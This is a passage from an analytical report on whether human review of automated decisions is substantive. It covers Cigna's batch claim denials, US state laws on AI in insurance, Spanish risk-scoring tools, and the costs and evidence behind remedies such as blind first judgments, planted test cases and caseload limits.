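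If a claim's combination was not on the list, the system sent it to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, to sign the denial. Former employees said that the doctors signed in batches without opening patients' files. One said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time". According to the internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

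Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in a lawsuit by patients. The company says medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the relevant coverage policy and other basic information before they approved a denial.

ProPublica also reported a figure from an internal scorecard that makes the exact average less important: one medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. A full-time employee works about 330 hours in two months, which leaves about ten seconds per claim even if this doctor did nothing else. That might be enough time to compare a code with a policy, but not to read a patient's record.

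These times do not show that the denials were wrong. Cigna argues that PxDx identified claims that failed its coverage policies, and the former executive who developed the system told PropublicA much the same. If the list was right and the codes were complete, approving the denials quickly harmed nobody, but the doctor's signature also added nothing, because the list had already produced the correct answer.

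One patient's case shows how the list could fail. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had bone pain, and his doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency. A $350 blood test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records did not show an earlier deficiency, which would have been hard to document without a test. An independent doctor overturned the decision seven months after the test. The second Cigna doctor's reasons referred to the patient's records, so consulting them does not guarantee a sensible review.

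Appeals can't show how common such mistakes were, because Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal. If 15,000 of 300,000 people appealed and 12,000 won, at least 4% of all the denials would have been wrong. The other 285,000 people might have accepted a correct decision, or they might have paid a few hundred dollars to avoid the trouble of appealing, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 4% to 99%.

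Cigna measured the speed of other kinds of review too. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes the experience of Debby Day, who worked there for nearly 15 years. She found wrong names, wrong body parts and wrong diseases in files that nurses had prepared. One file listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Day corrected the mistake, which prevented an almost certain denial. She said her managers told her to work faster and put her on a performance improvement plan.

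This is one former employee's account, and people, not software, made the mistakes. But it illustrates a problem with using review times to manage staff. A denial that a reviewer prevents may not appear in any report, so if managers compare only the minutes each reviewer spends, the most careful one looks like the worst.

The patients' lawsuit has not yet settled the facts. In March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed their main claim for benefits but allowed claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition to continue. He let those claims continue partly because Cigna's own rules required a doctor to evaluate whether care was needed, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend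 Deadlines* (2026). Under its proposed timetable, the two sides would still be arguing in March 2027 about whether the case can proceed as a class action.

### Since Cigna: laws that put a clinician in charge of denials

The Cigna figures are almost five years old, and many US states have since passed laws about how insurers use AI. California and Illinois did so in 2024, and Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas in 2025, according to KFF Health News' *Deadly Denials*. RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) lists seven more laws from 2026. Their most common requirement is that a qualified person, not software alone, must make any decision to deny care.

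A rule of this kind might not have changed much at Cigna, where a licensed doctor already signed every PxDx denial. What a law requires the doctor to do before signing matters more. The table shows whether a clinician could comply with each of five laws by looking only at the codes on a claim. The answers in the last column are interpretations based on legal and trade sources' summaries of the laws, and courts could disagree.

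| State | What the reviewer must do | Would a signature based on codes alone comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia (from January 2027) | A licensed provider reviews and approves the denial | Possibly, if "reviews" can mean checking the codes |
| Iowa (since July 2026) | A qualified reviewer makes the final decision and the insurer gives written reasons | Possibly, if the reasons cite the coverage policy |
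| Arizona (signed May 2025) | A medical director exercises independent medical judgment | Probably not |
| Washington (since June 2026) | A clinician evaluates the patient's history, the provider's recommendation and individual circumstances | No, because the codes don't contain all this |
| Indiana (since July 2026) | A person reviews the patient's medical record before an automated tool reduces a claim on grounds of medical necessity | No |

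The Arizona wording comes from *Can AI Replace Doctors* (2026), in the Arizona State Law Journal, and the Washington duties come from PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions*. Indiana's law, described in Mondaq's *State Legislatures Consider Oversight of Artificial Intelligence in Health Insurance Decisions*, covers only "downcoding", in which an insurer pays a claim at a lower rate than the provider billed. Compliance is easy to check because a log can show whether anyone opened the medical record, though it can't directly show whether a doctor exercised independent judgment.

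The laws also leave large gaps. Washington's and Iowa's rules, as these sources describe them, concern requests for approval before treatment, whereas PxDx was used to refuse payment after treatment. State insurance rules also generally don't apply to health plans that private employers fund themselves, because a federal law, ERISA, exempts them. Most workers with employer insurance are in such plans, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), so many of them can't rely on the new protections. The Trump administration has also asked Congress to override state AI laws that it considers cumbersome.

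ERISA, a federal law, requires a "full and fair" review of claims, but regulators have not explained what this means when an insurer uses AI. KFF describes a case in which the US Department of Labor accused a large claims administrator of denying claims in bulk without evaluating each one. The case ended in a settlement that compensated patients. Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans for older people, must have a health professional review denials based on medical necessity, and may not base these decisions on software that ignores individual circumstances.

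The government is itself testing AI in a pilot called WISeR, in which technology companies help decide whether traditional Medicare will cover certain services in six states. Tahir (2026) reports in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* that doctors and patients have called the trial "horrendous" and full of red tape. These complaints are good reason to investigate, but they don't show how often the software or the people reviewing it make errors.

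### Spain's rarely changed risk scores

Two Spanish systems are often cited as examples of rubber-stamping because officials rarely changed their results. VioGén, which Spanish police have used since 2007, estimates the risk that a woman who reports domestic violence will be attacked again. Officers answer a questionnaire, and the system calculates a risk level that guides how much protection she gets. Eticas, a Spanish foundation that audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that officers kept the calculated level in 95% of cases.

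RisCanvi assesses prisoners in Catalonia, including their risk of committing violent offences after release, and its results can influence parole decisions. The newspaper La Vanguardia reported in 2021 that prison staff disagreed with those results in only 3.2% of cases.

The VioGén figure is hard to interpret because officers could raise the risk level but not lower it. The 95% includes any cases in which an officer thought the level was too high but couldn't change it. The restriction is sensible, because an officer who wrongly lowers a score could leave a woman without protection. But an officer who reads every case closely and finds half the scores too high and the rest correct would have the same override rate as one who never questions them.

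Officers also supply the answers from which VioGén calculates its score. An officer who thinks a woman is in danger may answer a doubtful question in the way that raises the score and then have no need to change the result, so the officer's judgment would affect the score without appearing as an override. An officer could also fill in the form mechanically and accept whatever score results.

Later events don't easily settle the matter either. If an officer raises a woman's risk score and she then gets more protection and isn't attacked, either the officer was wrong about the danger or the protection worked. Staff may keep a prisoner they consider dangerous in prison, so nobody learns what that person would have done outside.

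These figures describe older practice, and Spain has since introduced a new version of VioGén. The EU AI Act classes a tool as high-risk if the police, or others acting on their behalf, use it to assess someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime or of reoffending. But the Act's oversight duties don't apply yet.

### Telling an accurate tool from an absent reviewer

Review times are most useful for ruling out careful review. Even an expert cannot read a ten-page medical record in two seconds. A long review time is much weaker evidence that the review was careful, because the reviewer may have left the file open during lunch.

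Average review times can also mislead. One doctor might spend two seconds on each of 45 simple claims and three minutes on each of five difficult ones, while another spends 20 seconds on each of the 50. Both average about 20 seconds, but only the first doctor had time to examine the difficult claims. To show this difference, an insurer would need to publish the distribution of times, preferably with the length of the files and whether the reviewer opened them.

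Override rates need to be separated by type of output and direction, as the red and green applicants show. Even then, the rates don't show whether the overrides were right, because a good reviewer and a bad one can have the same rate, as in the earlier error model. Telling them apart requires the correct answer in a sample of cases, including cases that nobody appealed.

An organisation could get this by taking a random sample of accepted outputs and having qualified people decide those cases again without seeing the tool's answer. Suppose the company with 8,000 red applicants rechecked 400 of them and found eight who deserved an interview. That would suggest about 160 among all 8,000, with a plausible range of roughly 70 to 310. If it found none, the managers' quick rejections would look much more defensible. The new reviewers would also make mistakes, so it would help to have two people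 decide each case separately.

| Data | What it would help to establish | Does anyone publish it? |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case and whether the reviewer opened the file | Whether careful review was possible | Cigna's figures became public through a leak; no routine source found |
| Overrides by type of output and direction | Which people get their results reconsidered | Only overall rates for the Spanish tools |
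| Numbers of denials, and whether AI was involved | Whether denials rise when insurers use AI | Some US states are starting to collect or publish parts of this |
| Independent decisions on a random sample | How many errors the tool makes and reviewers miss | No routine source found |

State reporting requirements will modestly improve the data. According to the American Medical Association, Maryland's insurers must tell the regulator every quarter whether they used AI or another software tool in an adverse decision. RISE reports that Washington requires annual reports on denials made with AI's help, and that Utah will require insurers to publish approval and denial statistics from January 2027. A Rhode Island bill that would have required regulators to collect data on insurers' use of AI failed in 2025.

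None of the three states' reporting duties, as these sources describe them, covers how long reviews take, how often reviewers overrule the software, or whether they are right to do so. If Maryland's figures showed that denials doubled after an insurer adopted a tool, regulators would have good reason to examine it. But the figures alone wouldn't show whether the tool was wrongly denying necessary care or catching unjustified claims that people used to miss.

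External review is the nearest thing to an independent second decision in American health insurance, and KFF says it is open to everyone with private coverage. Van Terheyden won his case this way. The reviewer doesn't work for the insurer and examines the patient's record, so the results are better evidence of whether a denial was justified than the insurer's own approval of it. But they cover only people who persist with an appeal that far. A regulator could send a random sample of unappealed denials to the same reviewers.

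## What would make review substantive, and what would it cost?

The main burden of substantive review is the time it takes. Reading 10,000 job applications for three minutes each takes 500 hours, while glancing at each for ten seconds takes about 28. Remedies that take less time can make reviewers more alert or show how many errors they catch, but few have good experimental support, and most work only if someone reads the files.

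### Asking for a judgment before showing the output

A vendor can hide a tool's output until the reviewer has made a provisional decision. A recruiter would read a CV, choose "interview" or "reject", and only then see the score. If the score conflicted with that choice, the recruiter would look at the CV again before making a final decision.

The recruiter then starts with an opinion that the tool hasn't influenced, and the employer gets a record of how often the tool changes people's minds. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites two studies as evidence that preliminary decisions can improve how people use an algorithm's advice. But answering first was not enough to protect the physicians in the skin-disease experiment from wrong advice.

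Confidence may affect whether people keep their first answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analyzes 206 trials in which 27 participants initially disagreed with an AI. The more confident they were, the less likely they were to adopt its answer, even after the researchers adjusted for whether the participant or the AI was right. Confidence may therefore lead people to keep wrong first answers as well as right ones. The analysis was exploratory and did not compare answering first with seeing the AI's answer first.

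Judging first also uses up most of the time the tool was supposed to save. A recruiter in a hurry could defeat the feature by clicking "reject" on every CV just to see the score. The EDPS suggests asking for a prior decision in non-urgent tasks, partly because this helps detect automation bias.

### Telling reviewers about errors

*Check the box!* compared two kinds of instruction in an experiment where participants chose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. The researchers told one group that the system could make errors and another that they were responsible for the decision, while a third received only general information. The warning about errors made people check the output more thoroughly, but the reminder of responsibility did not.

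The experiment found only a correlation between checking and better choices, so the warning itself may not have improved anyone's decisions. Still, a vendor can easily add a warning about errors and make it specific. A recruiter can learn what to look for from "This tool often misses foreign nursing degrees," but not from "You are responsible for this decision."

The EDPS recommends showing reviewers examples of the system's failures during training, because this can reduce automation bias. Green accepts that training helps but argues that it can't eliminate the bias. The evidence from the Pakistani trial is consistent with Green's view.

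Feedback may help reviewers more than explanations do. *Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023) describes an online experiment that Walter ran with two colleagues. A simple explanation of a biased algorithm helped more participants identify the bias but did not improve their decisions on average. Feedback on past decisions improved both bias detection and decisions. Recruiters rarely get such feedback about people they reject, so an employer would have to create it, for example by having a colleague reread some rejected applications.

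### Measuring what reviewers catch

Threat Image Projection, a system used in airport security, inserts fictional weapons and other threats into X-ray images at unpredictable times and immediately tells screeners whether they found each one. The EDPS presents this as a way to keep reviewers attentive when real errors are rare, but gives no figures on how much it improves detection.

A hiring tool could do something similar by giving red scores to invented applicants who are clearly qualified. If a manager rejects all 20 such applicants, the manager probably isn't reading the red files. If the manager catches eight of the 20 errors, the estimated detection rate is 40%, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 64%. The test would also reveal little about how well managers catch subtle errors, because the planted ones have to be clear enough for everyone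 to agree on the right answer.

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, lists regularly planting errors, provided this doesn't harm anyone or make reviewers perform worse. It also lists periodically testing how well reviewers decide without the system. Both practices can produce evidence that is not available from ordinary override logs.

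Sampling decision logs finds real errors instead of invented ones. The EDPS gives 10% as an example rate and wants samples to include both positive and negative outcomes. In hiring, this means rereading rejected applications as well as successful ones. The EDPS also advises larger samples where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

Sampling comes too late for the people affected unless the employer holds rejection letters until the check is complete. It also misses most of them, but the employer can find some of the others by looking for patterns in the mistakes. If three of the eight mistakes in a sample involve foreign nursing degrees, someone can search all the rejected applications for similar degrees.

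Logs of what reviewers open and change can help an organisation prove that review took place. The Dutch data protection regulator criticised the country's tax authority, the Belastingdienst, saying that meaningful human intervention did not always follow an automated selection, or that the tax authority could not demonstrate it. Without records, an organisation can't easily show a regulator whether the intervention happened.

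However, targets based on logs can make review worse. The EDPS lists error detection and override frequency as possible performance measures. If a tool is wrong 5% of the time and a manager requires recruiters to override 5% of its decisions, recruiters who pick them at random would raise the error rate to 9.5%. A target for catching planted errors would be safer, as long as the employer also counts how often recruiters change correct outputs.

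### Time and permission to disagree

The EDPS recommends a maximum workload for each shift, no other tasks during review, and breaks after emotionally demanding decisions. At three minutes per application, a recruiter could read 140 in seven hours. A product could display this limit or warn the employer when a recruiter exceeds it, but the employer has to hire enough recruiters or accept that the work will take longer.

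Limiting caseloads would not make review substantive if managers punished reviewers for disagreeing with the system. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could override it, but according to the EDPS they had too many cases and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which automatically matched tax and welfare records to find overpayments, performance targets rewarded staff for the number of debt notices they processed, and many issued notices without proper review.

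These cases show how oversight can fail, but not how much limiting caseloads would improve it. A useful experiment would give similar recruiters the same applications, vary only the number they had to review each day, and measure how many errors they caught and how many correct decisions they wrongly overturned.

### What a vendor can build and what an employer must provide

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, divides its advice into people, technology and design, process, and governance. In *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), it introduces practical questions and examples, and warns that time pressure or an unclear system can affect the result of a review. The authority had discussed the draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), with other European regulators, so the draft may also indicate how they would assess a reviewer's role.

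The Dutch advice is stricter than the ICO's draft in one respect. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), reviewers should consider all relevant factors, including ones the algorithm did not use. In the ICO's lateness example, the manager would then have to ask why the employee was late. No vendor can guarantee that reviewers will consider every relevant factor, because the missing fact may not be in the software.

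| Remedy | What a vendor can build | What an employer must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Judging first | A screen that hides the score until the recruiter has chosen | Time to read every application |
| Warnings about errors | Specific notices beside the affected outputs | Training with real mistakes |
| Planted errors | Invented applicants that the system removes before they affect real ones | Someone who acts on poor results |
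| Caseload limits | A count of files and a warning when it gets too high | Enough staff, and no penalty for careful work |
| Sampling | A random selection of rejected applicants, with scores hidden | A second reader who can reopen a case |
| Logs | A record of files opened, changes and reasons | Someone who studies the patterns |
| Power to stop | A control that pauses all pending rejections | Protection for the person who uses it |

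Vendors have more influence than this division might suggest. They choose whether bulk rejection is easier than reading, and whether a customer can turn off a check. The ICO expects developers of recruitment tools to review their design and marketing in light of its findings on human involvement, and suggests they may need to give customers new advice.

### The cost of reading 10,000 applications

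The ICO gives the example of a company that receives about 10,000 applications for 100 jobs. The review times below are assumptions, and three minutes per application is fairly short. The earlier estimate assumed ten minutes per application and came to nearly 1,700 hours.

| Time per application | Total time | Cost at £25 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Ten seconds | About 28 hours | About £700 |
| Three minutes | 500 hours | £12,500 |
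| Three minutes each by two independent reviewers | 1,000 hours | £25,000 |

Three-minute reviews cost about £118 more per hire than ten-second glances. This is probably a small share of the cost of recruiting and training a graduate. The company could usually afford it, but the benefit is harder to judge.

In the invented example from the discussion of workplace evidence, 160 of the 8,000 applicants the tool scored red were good. Reading all the red applications for three minutes each would take 400 hours. If recruiters spotted 70% of the mistakes, they would find 112 good applicants, or one for about every three and a half hours of work. But the company needed only 100 people and had already found 400 suitable ones among the green applicants. Most of the benefit would therefore go to the 112 applicants, while the company would pay for the review.

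Vendors therefore have a reason to keep review quick. Suppose two tools are equally accurate, but one lets recruiters reject all low-scoring applicants in one step and the other makes them read each application for three minutes. The second tool would take this company about 470 more hours a year. Employers told the ICO that automation reduced hiring time, so many would see the extra hours as a defect.

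Buyers also find it hard to compare the quality of review. A vendor can easily demonstrate an override button, but few can say what share of wrong scores their customers' recruiters catch. If vendors published how often recruiters caught deliberately planted errors, buyers would have some evidence of how well the review works, although good results with one employer's staff might not carry over to another's.

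A buyer would have more reason to pay for substantive review if good applicants were scarce. Suppose a hospital needs ten specialist nurses and receives 200 applications, of which only 15 are suitable. If the tool rejects six of the 15, the hospital can't fill all ten posts. Reading all 200 applications would take ten hours and cost much less than months of agency staff.

Legal risk can also affect how much employers spend on review. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) advises employers to treat the ICO's recruitment report as a strong signal that enforcement may follow if they fall short. An employer has a reason to pay for logs and staff time if it expects a regulator to ask for evidence, but it will probably buy only an approval button if it expects the regulator to ask only whether a human clicked one.

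### Should institutions have to justify a tool first?

Green thinks laws rely too much on reviewers. He examined 41 policies and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven called for meaningful human involvement. None required anyone to test how people worked with an algorithm before an agency adopted it.

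Green's first objection is that people usually can't provide the oversight these policies assume. His second is that the promise of oversight makes it easier to adopt a bad tool. For example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a score predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. It upheld one sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because a score is useful only if it is allowed to change some decisions, and then it needs to be good enough to do so.

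He wants public agencies to justify a tool in writing before they use it. An agency would have to show that the task suits an algorithm, that the tool is trustworthy, and that the proposed human oversight works. Researchers would test the oversight first with ordinary people in a laboratory and then with the officials who would use the tool. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's written justification. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar process, in which the city council must approve surveillance technology.

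The first objection is too broad in light of newer evidence. Clinicians reading knee scans corrected most of the tool's errors, and even Green cites a study in which child welfare staff overrode many mistakes. But reviewers failed in enough other experiments that it is reasonable, as he proposes, for an organisation not to assume that oversight works until it has evidence.

The objection that human oversight legitimises bad tools applies more strongly to the GDPR and the FDA's exemption than to the AI Act, because involving a human can free a company from other duties only under the first two. Green shows that officials use oversight to defend controversial tools, but does not show how many of those tools they would have rejected without it.

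His proposal would also be hard to apply to private companies. A city council can't sensibly vote on every employer's CV-screening tool. Data protection law already requires employers to assess risky uses of personal data in advance, which resembles the written justification he wants. But the ICO found that some employers had started without completing this assessment, and that many of the assessments it reviewed lacked required content. If no one checks a written justification, it can become a formality, just as a reviewer's signature can.

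### Should oversight have to pass a test?

Walter proposed a narrower change while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. Before a high-risk system went on sale, its assessment would have to include a test of whether human oversight prevented harm. The simplest test would compare the final decisions with those the system would have made alone. If people made the results worse, the law should limit or prohibit their involvement.

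Green explicitly rejects simply removing human oversight, so Walter is wrong to say that Green would abandon it altogether. Both want evidence before anyone relies on oversight. They differ mainly in what else they would ask. A tool that violated people's rights could pass Walter's test if reviewers corrected its errors, but Green would still reject it.

A failed test doesn't show whether to remove the reviewer or the tool. The policy brief emphasises limiting the reviewer's role, while Walter writes in The Parliament Magazine that a system should not go into use in its current form if people can't prevent its biases. Both can be right, because reviewers should step back when a tool is accurate and they only add mistakes, but nobody should yet use a tool that causes serious harm they miss.

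The test would have to be large. If a tool is wrong 5% of the time and reviewers catch 67% of its errors, then by the earlier error formula they improve the results only if they spoil fewer than about 3.5% of correct outputs. If they spoiled three of 100 correct outputs in a test, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.6% to 8.5%, so the test would not show whether they helped or harmed. When the true rate is this close to the threshold, finding out could take thousands of correct outputs.

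A vendor's test also can't guarantee results at a workplace the vendor doesn't control. Reviewers may have three minutes per file in the test but ten seconds at work. The vendor could state the workload at which its test succeeded, and an employer that exceeded that workload would then have to run its own test. Article 14 as adopted requires neither the statement nor the employer's test, although the draft European standard on human oversight has a clause on testing for automation bias.

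### Who takes the blame?

Madeleine Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, warns that the nearest human can take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. She calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In a passage the EDPS quotes, she adds that people are bad at taking over from a machine at the last minute in an emergency.

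Green gives an example from Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. All three companies behind the technology blamed the investigators. The police chief also blamed sloppy investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer, but its leaders had chosen the system.

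The investigators could still have done better, as Green acknowledges. Someone who has the time, evidence and authority to catch an obvious mistake should bear some responsibility for ignoring it. Elish's warning is strongest where the reviewer lacked time, evidence or authority. It also seems to fit policing and medicine better than hiring, where a wrong rejection usually stays hidden and nobody gets blamed.

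Threatening reviewers with blame may not make them more careful, since reminding participants of their responsibility in the hiring experiment did not increase checking. The EDPS recommends investigating the causes of a failure instead of looking for a scapegoat, and letting reviewers stop a system without fear of reprisal. Logging each reviewer's workload beside their decisions would also help, because investigators could see when a manager had assigned a recruiter too many files to review properly, such as 600 in an afternoon.

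### What a human offers besides accuracy

Defenders of human oversight argue that it has purposes that error rates don't measure. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) mentions dignity, legitimacy and accountability, and adds that people are more likely to trust a system if they know a human is involved. It also acknowledges that people often oversee algorithms badly.

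The argument from dignity is persuasive when a decision depends on someone's circumstances. Suppose an applicant left work for three years to care for a parent. A recruiter can ask about this and decide how much it matters, and there may be no correct answer to check that decision against. An accuracy test wouldn't measure the value of that conversation. But a ten-second glance doesn't give the applicant that attention. If the employer then says that a person considered the application, it gives the applicant a false reason to trust the decision.

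Accountability requires someone who can explain a decision and has the power to change it. CAIDP, a campaign group, told the Dutch authority that human intervention must be "active, informed, empowered, and accountable". A recruiter who can only repeat the tool's score does not meet this standard. The manager who chose the tool and its pass mark might explain the decision better, even without having seen the application.

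People also need a way to contest a decision, but this doesn't always require a human to make the initial decision. An applicant can challenge an automated rejection if the employer discloses it, explains it and has someone reconsider it properly. The case for having a human decide initially is stronger when a correction would come too late, such as after the employer has hired someone else.

### Automation with a right of appeal

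Some decisions may be better without a routine reviewer. Green would let a trustworthy algorithm make most or all of a decision that needs little discretion, because too much human involvement could make the results worse. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 studies in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses occurred in decision tasks, and when the AI was better than the people. The combination wasn't necessarily worse than people alone, and some combinations did well, but adding a person to an accurate tool can make the results worse.

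Suppose the company with 10,000 applicants lets the tool reject people and allows them to appeal. If 1% of the 9,900 unsuccessful applicants appeal and each case takes half an hour, the appeals take about 50 hours. Rereading a random sample of 400 red applications takes another 20 hours. The total is about 70 hours, compared with 500 for reading every application.

The cheaper option also helps far fewer people directly. If the 160 wrongly rejected applicants appeal at the same rate as everyone else, only one or two will. The sample would find about eight more, while full reading would find 112 of the 160. Green criticises appeals because they put the burden on people who may not know their rights or have the means to use them, and because the remedy can come slowly.

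The sample could still help many of the others if the company acted on it before sending any rejections. If it showed that the tool consistently misread foreign qualifications, the vendor could correct the tool and rerun it on all 8,000 red applications, which would take little staff time. Errors without a common cause would remain, and someone would still have to read the files to find them.
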